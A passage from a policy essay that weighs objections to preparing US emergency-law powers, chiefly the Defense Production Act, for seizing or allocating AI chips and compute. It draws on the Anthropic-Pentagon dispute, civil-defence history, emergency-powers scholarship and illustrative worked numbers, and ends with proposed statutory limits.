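The Congressional Research Service had found no Senate companion to the bill as of 13 August. When Congress extended the DPA that summer, it changed only its expiry date, in a single sentence of the stopgap funding law between provisions on food aid and fees for regulating toxic chemicals. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* gives the votes on the whole law as 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House, so most members voted to extend the Act without having to take a position on how it should work.

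H.R. 7688 had not become law by 5 December. Its sponsors might still attach it to a larger bill, since Congress extended the DPA through the annual defense bill in December 2025. But Congress is due to adjourn a week after the 11 December deadline, according to the utility association APPA. If the bill doesn't pass before a new Congress begins in January, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

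## The objection that preparation signals intent

If a government drafts orders for taking over AI chips and rehearses carrying them out, others may conclude that it plans to take over the chips, and react before it has decided whether to. A rival country might speed up its own AI programme or sabotage the first government's, a company might build its next data centre abroad, and citizens might stop believing what officials tell them about AI. The government would then have caused part of the crisis it was preparing for.

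Almost any government would commandeer chips in a big enough war, and rivals and companies already know that. So the objection holds only if preparing makes people think the government will use its powers soon, or without a serious emergency.

Nobody appears to have published a full version of this argument about emergency law and AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang come closest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), but they object to a government crash programme to build AI far beyond human ability, not to legal planning. Most of the rest of the argument comes from Cold War disputes over civil defence, and applying it to AI takes some guesswork.

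### How much preparation reveals

Preparation is weaker evidence that a government intends to act when many governments prepare without intending to.

In a hypothetical group of 100 governments, 20 intend to act, and 90% of those 20 prepare. The table compares the case where 60% of the other 80 also prepare with the case where only 10% do.

| | 60% of the others prepare | 10% of the others prepare |
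|---|---:|---:|
| Intend to act, and prepare | 18 | 18 |
| Don't intend to act, but prepare | 48 | 8 |
| All governments that prepare | 66 | 26 |
| Chance that a government that prepares intends to act | 27% | 69% |

For the first column, Bayes' rule gives (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6), or about 0.27. Preparation is strong evidence of intent only if governments with no plans to act would rarely prepare.

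The percentages are invented, but they help to sort real preparations by how much they reveal about intent. A list of legal powers and the officials who hold them reveals little, because any careful ministry might make one. A draft order naming one developer, or an unscheduled exercise during a contract dispute, reveals much more.

Preparation reveals the least about intent when the law requires it. The regular exercises in the DPA Modernization Act, for instance, would take place whoever was president. If all 100 governments had to prepare, observers who learned that one was preparing would still put the chance of intent at 20%.

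A small rise in the perceived chance of a takeover can still matter to someone who was already close to acting. Suppose a company would lose $1 billion if the government took over its data centre, and could avoid the risk by spending an extra $300 million to build abroad. Building abroad makes sense if the company thinks the chance of a takeover is above 30%. A rise from 20% to 27% wouldn't change its decision, but a rise to 69% would. If building abroad cost only $250 million extra, the rise to 27% would be enough to change its decision.

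For the United States, 20% is probably too low a starting point. The Pentagon has already threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic. In October 2026 Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with the company, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools on AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls*. The government also owns stakes in 40 companies. *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) calls these stakes "bids for control, without an exit strategy".

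An observer who started at 60% for these reasons would move to 69% after learning that the government was making routine preparations. Most of that observer's worry would come from what officials had already said and done.

### Rival states

Hendrycks and his co-authors discuss a proposal from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. They expect the project to use the DPA to channel AI chips into a desert compound that satellites would easily spot. China wouldn't wait quietly while the United States either gained a permanent advantage or lost control of its AI. China might try to disrupt the project with a cyberattack or even bomb the data centre.

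"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the threat of sabotage already restrains both the United States and China. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war it couldn't survive.

In their account, the project itself provokes China, and the DPA is just a way to get the chips. China would presumably react much the same way if Congress paid for them. But legal preparation could make a rival more nervous, because a government with its orders already drafted could start sooner and give less warning.

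Strategists had a similar dispute about civil defence. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense*, opponents of shelters argued that only a country that wanted to start a war would try to make itself less vulnerable to retaliation, and that in a crisis the other side might fire before the shelters were ready. Heritage, a conservative think tank that supported civil defence, described this argument to reject it, so the summary may not be entirely fair.

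The Heritage Foundation worried that the Soviet Union had much better civil defence than the United States, and argued that this gap could persuade Soviet leaders that their country could attack and survive the American response. On this view, more American shelters would make war less likely.

During the American shelter boom of the early 1960s, Time reported that the Soviet Union had been working on shelters for more than a decade, "routinely without public debate or fanfare". It was spending an estimated $500 million a year on civil defence, compared with $16.5 million in the United States.

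That routine approach didn't stop some American analysts in the 1970s from seeing the Soviet programme as a serious threat. But they were worried partly about what the shelters would let the Soviet Union survive, whatever its reasons for building them. Other analysts noted that American nuclear forces would go on alert if Soviet leaders actually began evacuating their cities. A written evacuation plan wouldn't have had the same effect.

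A country may also prepare out of fear. *The Effects of Nuclear War* describes much of American civil defence as a reaction to outside events, starting with the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. In the worked example, such a country would be one of the 48 that prepare without intending to act.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a shelter protects people from retaliation and a list of statutes doesn't. Fortifying data centres would be more like building shelters. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, countries could deter one another only by threatening missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Rivals would therefore have more reason to worry about a plan to move chips into fortified sites than about a list of officials who can sign a priority order.

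Still, a change in the law can cause alarm even if nothing is built. China had had a mobilization law since 2010, but revising it prompted a warning to foreign companies, so the new wording drew the attention. That is a reason to write the rules when tensions are low and avoid changing them afterward.

Alarm doesn't always lead to retaliation. The Netherlands has had an emergency law since 1952, but China restricted Nexperia's exports only after the Dutch government issued an order.

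### AI companies and investors

The best evidence of how companies would react comes from the Anthropic dispute. Because that dispute involved a threat and an exclusion, it probably overstates how they would react to a government that was only preparing.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, gave the strongest warning. Gizmodo quoted him as writing, "I could not possibly recommend starting an AI company in the United States." *Anthropic vs. the Pentagon* reports that he thought the DPA threat or the supply-chain designation could have a chilling effect on the whole industry.

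Investors calmed down quickly after the designation. Anthropic wasn't yet publicly traded, but Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* followed a contract meant to track the company's value when it went public. The implied value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, or 14%, on the news, then went back up after a day or two.

Anthropic also gained from public sympathy, and its app became the most downloaded in both the Apple and Android stores. Patrick Hable, an investor, told Fortune (2026) that he expected the dispute to be a "net positive" for the company. A less popular developer might not have recovered so easily.

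The designation's immediate effect was to push business away from Anthropic, not to push other companies away from government work. Several defense contractors began switching to other AI providers. Duffy recounts in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon shortly after the designation. She points out that OpenAI could enforce its limits on military use only by walking away, which Anthropic had also counted on being free to do.

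Duffy doesn't mention any developer moving chips abroad, but that isn't strong evidence that none were planning to. She was writing within days of the designation, data centres take much longer to build, and a company planning such a move would have little reason to announce it. Her main concern is slower damage to what she calls America's "trust premium". Customers, who can get cheap alternatives from Chinese developers, may value American AI less if they think the government can punish its makers for insisting on their contract terms.

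Anthropic described some of this risk in the prospectus for its share offering. Government contracts brought in less than 1% of its revenue, but the company warned that official attitudes could also affect its commercial customers (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows*, 2026). It thought the dispute could make customers delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also warned of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its position on AI safety (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026). Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings don't show how many customers had left.

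On 10 November, nine days before Anthropic went public, *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) outlined for investors how the government might take over the company. Two special shares control Anthropic. One lets a trust appoint most of the board, and the other, held by a company for the founders, has 50.1% of the votes. Neither carries any claim on Anthropic's economic value. Porcaro suggests that the government could seize just those two shares and argue that it owed far less than the $1.4 trillion the company hoped to be worth. He expects that shareholders would sue and engineers might leave, and he admits that a court might be sceptical.

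Porcaro's article didn't stop the sale, which the Associated Press described as the largest initial public offering on record. The shares rose 17% on their first day. This is weak evidence that such articles don't alarm investors, because many buyers probably never read Porcaro's. But even those who did would have learned nothing about what the president intended, because Porcaro wasn't writing on behalf of the government. Scholars and congressional researchers can therefore do much of the mapping without signaling that the government intends to act.

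### The public

Some people would welcome a sign that the government meant to take control. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), not to be confused with the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman, wants the American left to aim at expropriating AI companies. His readers might be disappointed by how little the existing seizure laws cover.

Others would fear that the government was preparing to rule without limits. They could already point to the secret orders that American presidents keep ready for emergencies.

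### Planning in secret

A government could try to avoid signaling intent by hiding its plans. The United States has done this since the Eisenhower administration with presidential emergency action documents, which are orders, proclamations and messages to Congress drafted in advance for the president to sign. The Brennan Center for Justice, which studies emergency powers, says the government has never declassified one and none has leaked. Secrecy has worked for about seventy years if the aim is only to keep rivals from reading the plans.

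Secrecy hasn't kept people from knowing that the plans exist. The George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (2018) lists a collection of drafts "for various possible events" in its public catalogue. Common Dreams (2022) describes official reports from the 1960s indicating that some drafts let the president detain "dangerous persons", censor the news and suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention.

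In 2004 officials under President George W. Bush began reviewing the documents. His presidential library released more than 500 pages about this review and later ones but withheld another 6,000, according to the Brennan Center for Justice (2022). The released pages indicate that some of the most disturbing early provisions were still in the documents in 2008. Outside lawyers would probably have challenged those provisions decades earlier if they had been able to read them.

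The review could also matter for AI. Part of it covered a law that lets the president take over or shut down communications networks in wartime, according to a New York Times report quoted in Hot Air's *Documents shed light on secret U.S. plans for apocalyptic scenarios* (2022). The law is almost certainly section 706 of the Communications Act. An order to cut a data centre's outside connections could already be drafted and need only a signature. The cloud companies wouldn't know, and neither would Congress, because no administration has shown it a modern version of the documents.

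When plans are secret, people often assume the worst. In March 2020 President Trump said he had the right to do things "that people don't even know about". According to CBS News' *Rewriting the limits of presidential powers*, he was probably referring to these documents. Former senator Gary Hart, who had held security clearances for most of fifty years, told the programme he had never heard of them.

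The Rutherford Institute, a civil liberties group, warns that a president could use emergency powers to become "a dictator for life". On the left, The Nation's *Just How Far Can Trump Go in an Emergency?* claims that officials began carrying out the secret orders within hours of the September 2001 attacks. Neither the public nor Congress can check that claim against the documents.

The Trump administration risks creating the same kind of suspicion about AI. In October it still hadn't published its framework for overseeing AI models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the framework a de facto licensing system. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered or even who was allowed to read it. A developer who doesn't know the rules may plan for stricter ones than the government intends.

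### Publishing limits and preparing to stop

A government can also reassure observers by publishing limits on its powers along with the powers themselves. In the worked example, 66 governments prepare, and 18 of them intend to act. Suppose half of the 48 harmless governments would accept binding limits, but only a sixth of the 18 would. That leaves 24 harmless governments and three that intend to act, so the chance that a government with limits intends to act is 3 in 27, or 11%. Observers would be less worried about such a government than they were before it started preparing.

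To be convincing, the limits have to be hard to escape. The president can easily withdraw a policy statement, so a government that intended to act would publish one too. A statute that required end dates and a vote in Congress would be much more convincing. Whatever it signalled about intent, it would also reassure companies and the public by reducing what the government could do to them.

Preparing to halt dangerous AI work, as well as to speed up AI development, could reassure rivals. China has less to fear from an American plan to shut down a runaway model than from one to give a single project all the chips. But a plan to halt AI work might frighten investors more than a priority order would, because a company gets paid for filling the order. In June, Roytburg (2026) already treated the government's ability to shut Anthropic down as a risk for potential buyers of its shares in *Anthropic’s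 IPO pitch has a new problem*.

Rivals might not believe the plan either. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that militaries want the same dangerous abilities that would prompt a pause, so no country can trust another's promise to stop unless it can verify that the other has stopped. They recommend that countries tell each other in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, make their data centres more transparent, and build them far from cities.

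The US government could apply the first of these ideas to emergency powers by telling China which events would and wouldn't lead the US to commandeer chips. The second is harder to accept, because information that lets a rival confirm a data centre is harmless could also help the rival plan an attack on it.

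## The objection that preparation weakens restraint

Preparing could also change how the government behaves. An official who has to find a lawyer, draft an order and work out who can sign it will probably save an emergency power for serious trouble. If colleagues have already done that work, he can use the power sooner and for smaller problems.

Suppose officials face twelve AI chip shortages over ten years and can allocate chips in each one. In the two serious shortages, an allocation would be worth $500 million to the public. In the ten minor ones, it would be worth $50 million. Every allocation costs other chip customers $70 million, which officials don't have to pay. Without preparation, delay and legal work cost the government $100 million per order, so officials act only in the two serious shortages. Preparation cuts that cost to $20 million, so they act in all twelve.

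| $ millions | Orders | Benefit | Government's own costs | Customers' losses | Net benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No preparation | 2 | 1,000 | 200 | 140 | 660 |
| Preparation | 12 | 1,500 | 240 | 840 | 420 |
| Preparation, and the government must cover customers' losses | 2 | 1,000 | 40 | 140 | 820 |

With these invented numbers, preparation alone does harm, because confusion had been keeping officials from acting in minor cases. But confusion is a poor way to restrain them, since it also delays the two orders worth making. If officials also had to cover the customers' losses, they would skip the minor orders and still issue the serious ones faster. The objection is therefore strongest against a government that makes its powers easier to use without adding new limits.

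### Jackson's two warnings

Justice Robert Jackson gave this worry its best-known form in his 1952 opinion in the steel seizure case. He suspected that the framers left a general emergency power out of the Constitution because they thought such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Jackson then looked at Germany, France and Britain, and concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controls them. That is a reason to set limits early, which Congress can't do without first discussing the powers.

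Eight years earlier, Jackson had dissented in *Korematsu v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. He thought a bad military order would usually end with the emergency, but a court ruling approving it would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for any later official with a plausible claim of urgent need.

Jackson's second warning applies more to court rulings than to plans. Every future defense secretary can cite the D.C. Circuit's decision upholding Anthropic's exclusion. A list of existing powers doesn't give anyone a new power. A secret legal opinion that reads a statute broadly is closer to what he feared, because officials can reuse it without telling anyone.

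### Gross on how emergency powers spread

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the legal scholar Oren Gross describes how this happens in practice. He focuses mainly on violent crises such as wars and terrorist attacks, but some of his examples are economic. Between the 1950s and the early 1970s, Israeli ministers rarely used their power to issue emergency regulations, and then mostly for security. After the 1973 war they began using it almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary policy. A scholar whom Gross cites thought that the power to order people back to work had a "narcotic effect" on officials, because it spared them difficult negotiations.

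He thinks this kind of drift becomes more likely as a law ages, because officials forget what the law was for. In 1971 the US government used the Feed and Forage Act, an 1861 law, to fund its invasion of Cambodia. Each crisis also changes what people will accept in the next one. In 1988 the British government limited the right to silence in Northern Ireland, saying it was doing so to fight terrorism. Six years later Parliament applied almost the same rules to criminal suspects in England and Wales, and many of the people who objected had said nothing about the 1988 limits.

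Gross thinks officials may sometimes have to break the law in a grave enough crisis, as long as they admit it openly. The public or the legislature would then decide whether to approve their actions or punish them. Because officials couldn't be sure of approval, they would break the law only when a great deal was at stake. The law itself would stay strict, so Congress wouldn't write a power to seize data centres. A president who had to seize one to stop a runaway model would do so illegally, admit it, and face the judgment of the public or Congress.

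In 1952, Congress similarly neither approved nor condemned President Truman's steel seizure, although he claimed to be acting legally. The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus has criticized Gross on this point. According to *Secrets and Lies*, an article on intelligence agencies, critics think Gross overestimates how willing "skittish publics" are to rein in officials. Voigt (2021), in *Contracting for Catastrophe*, adds that such proposals don't explain how a country gets back to normal.

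The proposal has two further problems when applied to AI. The public can't judge a seizure on a classified network, and a cloud company that obeyed an openly illegal order would have trouble claiming the DPA's protection from lawsuits, so it might refuse when its help was most urgent. The threat of punishment has also weakened since Gross wrote, because in 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for their official acts.

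### Posner and Vermeule's defence of discretion

Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that courts should give the executive more freedom in an emergency, because speed matters more and the added security can justify a greater risk of abuse. They reject the ratchet theory, in which every crisis leaves the executive with more power than before, arguing that nobody has identified a mechanism that lets these powers grow but keeps them from shrinking. They think long-term changes in technology and population better explain the growth of presidential power.

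The DPA's history gives them some support. Congress let the Act's wage and price controls and its power to condemn property end in 1953, and President Trump revoked the AI reporting order on his first day back in office.

But Gross does offer a mechanism for the ratchet, which is that officials find it convenient to work with fewer limits and don't want to give that up. Even without a ratchet, preparation could weaken restraint if officials use a power more when it is easier to use, and Posner and Vermeule's argument doesn't rule that out.

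Their better point is that more executive power isn't necessarily bad. Vermeule (2008) asks whether the executive gets more new authority in an emergency than rational legislators would give it. In the chip example, legislators who counted the customers' losses would have approved the two serious orders and refused the other ten. A rise in the number of orders therefore isn't enough to show abuse without looking at what the orders were for.

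### Whether countries use easier powers more often

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have tested part of the objection across countries, using an index they built that scores a constitution's emergency rules from 0 to 1. Half of the index measures how easy it is to declare an emergency, based on how many people or bodies must declare it, how many must approve, and how many kinds of event qualify. The other half measures the powers the government gains, such as suspending rights, dissolving parliament, censoring the media or taking property. The average score rose from 0.23 in 1950 to almost 0.35 in 2011, so the DPA isn't the only emergency law to have grown.

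*Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2018) studied emergency declarations between 1985 and 2014, when at least 137 countries made at least one. Governments that could declare emergencies more easily did so more often after natural disasters, but not after political turmoil. In a later summary of the study, Voigt wrote only that easier rules lead to more declarations, omitting the exception for political turmoil. The distinction matters for AI because a chip shortage may be more like a natural disaster, while a fight with a developer over military contracts is political.

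The same study found that countries without constitutional emergency provisions declared emergencies significantly more often than countries with them. Governments without such provisions usually rely on ordinary statutes, as the United States mostly does. This finding makes it harder to argue that leaving the rules unwritten will restrain a government.

The pandemic gave the two economists a second test, because nearly every government faced the same threat at about the same time. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, followed 158 countries day by day and estimated what made a declaration more likely. This time the ease of declaring an emergency had no clear effect, but the amount of extra power a declaration would give the government had a large effect, in democracies as well as autocracies. Their estimates also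 show that declarations became more likely as infections rose, so their conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was "irrelevant" goes too far.

They also found that some governments used other powers instead. Among democracies whose leaders had little power to rule by decree, 79% declared an emergency. Where leaders had more of that power, 41% or 60% did, depending on how much an emergency would add to their power. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees and never declared a state of emergency. The Pentagon acted similarly in February 2026, when it threatened Anthropic with the DPA and then used a procurement law. If Congress tightens only the DPA, officials may turn to whichever statute is still easy to use.

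The same group has also studied misuse of emergency powers. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and judged 115 of them, about 13%, unlawful. Unlawful emergencies were more common where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring one. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) similarly found that more permissive rules were associated with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour during the pandemic.

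Emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. The finding doesn't show that governments behave worse under this legislative check, because stricter rules create more ways to break the law, such as skipping the second chamber's vote.

Emergencies may do lasting damage too. Lührmann and Rooney, in *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the usual risk in a given year were 4%, the risk during a state of emergency would be 7%. Some leaders may have declared an emergency because they already meant to weaken democracy, in which case the emergency was their tool rather than the original cause.

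This research is an imperfect guide to AI because it covers national states of emergency, which usually affect rights and parliaments, while a DPA order needs no declaration and may affect a single company. Countries also differ in ways that statistical controls may miss. Most importantly, the index measures legal hurdles, not whether officials have rehearsed. A government could hold an exercise every year and still need parliament's approval to act. The research is therefore better evidence about which legal limits to write than about whether to prepare.

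### How the Defense Production Act grew

Congress has greatly broadened the DPA's definition of "national defense" since the Korean War. It added emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security in 2009. *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, from the National Taxpayers Union (NTU), quotes Phil Gramm, then chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, who called the Act "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". He was reacting to its use in California's energy crisis, two years before the 2003 expansion.

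Presidents have used the Act for purposes that have little to do with war. In May 2022 President Biden used it to get ingredients to makers of baby formula ahead of other customers, after a recall and a factory closure caused a shortage. The next month he used it to support the production of heat pumps and solar panels. The formula shortage was a real emergency, but it counts as a matter of national defense only on a broad reading of the term.

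The energy funding of October 2026 went further in this direction. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announces up to $150 million for refineries and lists lower prices for families among its aims. Its legal basis is the president's finding that refining capacity is essential to national defense. The same month, the department put $42 million into the Constitution Pipeline and up to $50 million into power lines in Virginia and West Virginia. Roll Call reported that officials announced the pipeline money alongside a Republican congressman in a very close race. Vice President Vance announced help for a Texas refinery during a trip to campaign for a Senate candidate.

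The projects may still be worthwhile, and fuel does matter to the military. But the timing does not look like a response to a sudden threat. Grabow complains that administrations of both parties use the Act to subsidize favoured industries, and these cases support that complaint.

The subsidies are weaker evidence that preparation caused the drift. The October money came from $1 billion that Congress had provided in July 2025 with almost no instructions, so officials had a budget to spend as well as a law to use. The subsidies also don't compel anyone. Officials who stretch the meaning of "national defense" to pay a willing refinery might hesitate to stretch it as far against a company that will sue.

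The evidence from the Act's compulsory powers is mixed. Agencies have trained staff and standard forms for priority orders, and they issue hundreds of thousands a year. That fits the objection, though most of those orders are for the military supplies Congress had in mind. The Commerce Department has had written allocation rules since 1998, but allocation stayed rare until the mask shortage of 2020, so written rules alone clearly weren't enough to make officials use that power.

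The Sable pipeline order fits the objection better, because it came only days after the Justice Department opinion supporting it. A settled legal answer made it easier for the government to act. But the government appears to have asked for the opinion because it already wanted the pipeline running, which is different from a neutral review years in advance.

### Whether the 2023 order made the 2026 threat easier

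Some critics of President Biden's 2023 reporting order, the first prominent use of the DPA on AI developers, thought it would lead to worse uses of the Act. NTU warned while Biden was still in office that a later administration might use it to restrict AI models according to its own ideology. NTU was right that the next administration would find its own use for the Act, although in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to remove a developer's restrictions rather than add any.

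The order may have helped him by treating advanced AI as a matter of national defense, which NTU had disputed, and by getting large developers used to compulsory demands under the Act. Supporters of Biden's order also had a harder time arguing in 2026 that the DPA had nothing to do with AI, though they could still object to a particular use.

On the first point, NTU doubted that AI mattered much to national defense, partly because no model had yet matched a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Models reached that standard in 2025, which weakens that argument. The Pentagon would have had good reason to regard AI as important to defense even if Biden had never signed the order.

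The legal link between the two episodes is weak. Biden used section 705, which covers information, while Hegseth threatened to compel a company to supply its product, which comes under Title I. The wording he needed dates from 1950. The first Trump administration's use of Title I on General Motors in 2020 was a much closer precedent. Trump had also revoked Biden's order more than a year before the threat.

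Earlier debate also made the threat easier to resist. Rozenshtein's analysis of the threat could quote Baker's 2021 argument for reading Title I narrowly. Bullock and Dodge, who had studied how to apply the Act to AI, quickly doubted the government's case.

Biden's order probably made using the DPA on an AI company seem more normal, but it did little for Hegseth's legal position. A Pentagon memo citing the order would be a good reason to give the order more weight.

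### Whether silence would be safer

The Act's wording was broad long before anyone applied it to AI. Even if scholars and officials had never discussed that use, a defense secretary's lawyers could quickly have found the word "allocate" in the text. The lack of discussion would mostly have hurt the companies, which would have had less time to prepare a defence.

Vague laws also invite abuse. A published list of what the procurement laws allow wouldn't have stopped Hegseth from announcing his ban on business with Anthropic, but it would have let contractors see the same day that no statute authorized it.

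Debate can also narrow a power. In the 1970s, a Senate committee's mapping of old national emergencies led to new limits in the National Emergencies Act. Those limits haven't held up very well. In 1983 Congress lost its easiest way to end an emergency, and Gross cites research showing that presidents have found ways around the restrictions in IEEPA, the sanctions law.

Voigt gives a further reason to write rules early. People tend to overreact after a shock, and rules agreed beforehand can protect both citizens and politicians from their own later decisions. Posner and Vermeule doubt that laws can control panic. They may be right about the president, who feels the same fear as everyone else, but a rule is more likely to work if someone other than the president has to enforce it.

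### Limits that could keep a prepared power in check

Bjørnskov and Voigt's pandemic results suggest that limits on emergency powers should start with what an order lets officials do, because governments responded more to the extra power available than to how hard it was to get. For AI, Congress could say that an order for computing time gives the government no right to change a developer's model or its terms of use. Officials would then have less reason to invent a chip shortage to win a contract dispute.

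Next, each order should have its own short end date. The DPA's sunset clause hasn't kept Congress from broadening the Act. Gross doubted in 2003 that the sunset clauses in the Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed after the September 2001 attacks, would make much difference. An order that lapses after 30 days unless someone justifies it again is harder to forget than a law that comes up for renewal every five years.

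Bjørnskov and Voigt recommend time limits, automatic expiry of any laws passed during an emergency, and court review afterwards. They admit that experience with court review is "not entirely encouraging". The proposals are sensible, but their study didn't test whether any of them work.

Legislative renewal is a stronger check when the order ends unless Congress votes to keep it. Legislatures can move quickly if they have to. Voigt points out that Congress passed the Patriot Act, which runs to more than 300 pages, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Forty-five days is far too slow to stop someone copying a stolen model, but quick enough to decide whether a set-aside of chips should continue for a third month. The Patriot Act's speed is also a warning, because a frightened Congress may approve whatever the president asks for.

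An outside trigger would make someone other than the president confirm that the emergency exists. US law has very little of this:

| Power | What the executive must decide | Who else must agree first |
|---|---|---|
| DPA priority order | The program is necessary or appropriate for national defense | Nobody |
| DPA control of a civilian market | The material is scarce and essential, and other methods would cause hardship | Nobody |
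| Emergency electricity order | A shortage or another cause has created an emergency | Nobody |
| Economic sanctions under IEEPA | A foreign threat amounts to a national emergency | Nobody |
| Closing wire communications | There is a war or a threat of war | Nobody |
| Compulsory order under § 3816 | Prompt delivery is in the interest of national security | Nobody, but Congress gets notice and a 60-day wait for large orders |

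The new trigger in H.R. 7688 wouldn't change this much, because the president can declare a national emergency himself.

A better trigger is hard to design. In an early draft of *The Determinants of Emergency Constitutions*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2015) imagine an emergency that starts automatically after an earthquake above a set strength, and say they know of no country that does this. Congress could try a similar trigger for chips, such as one that applies when average delivery times exceed six months. But a fixed threshold can go out of date quickly, as the computing threshold in the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule did, and no numerical threshold would cover the theft of a model.

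Congress could instead ask an independent official to certify the shortage, but in 1986 the Supreme Court stopped it from giving executive duties to the head of its own audit agency. An official inside the executive branch may not be independent enough, since Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. A vote in Congress is therefore the most dependable outside check available. In a fast crisis, the first order would have to come before the vote, so the president would still judge the shortage alone for the first days or weeks.
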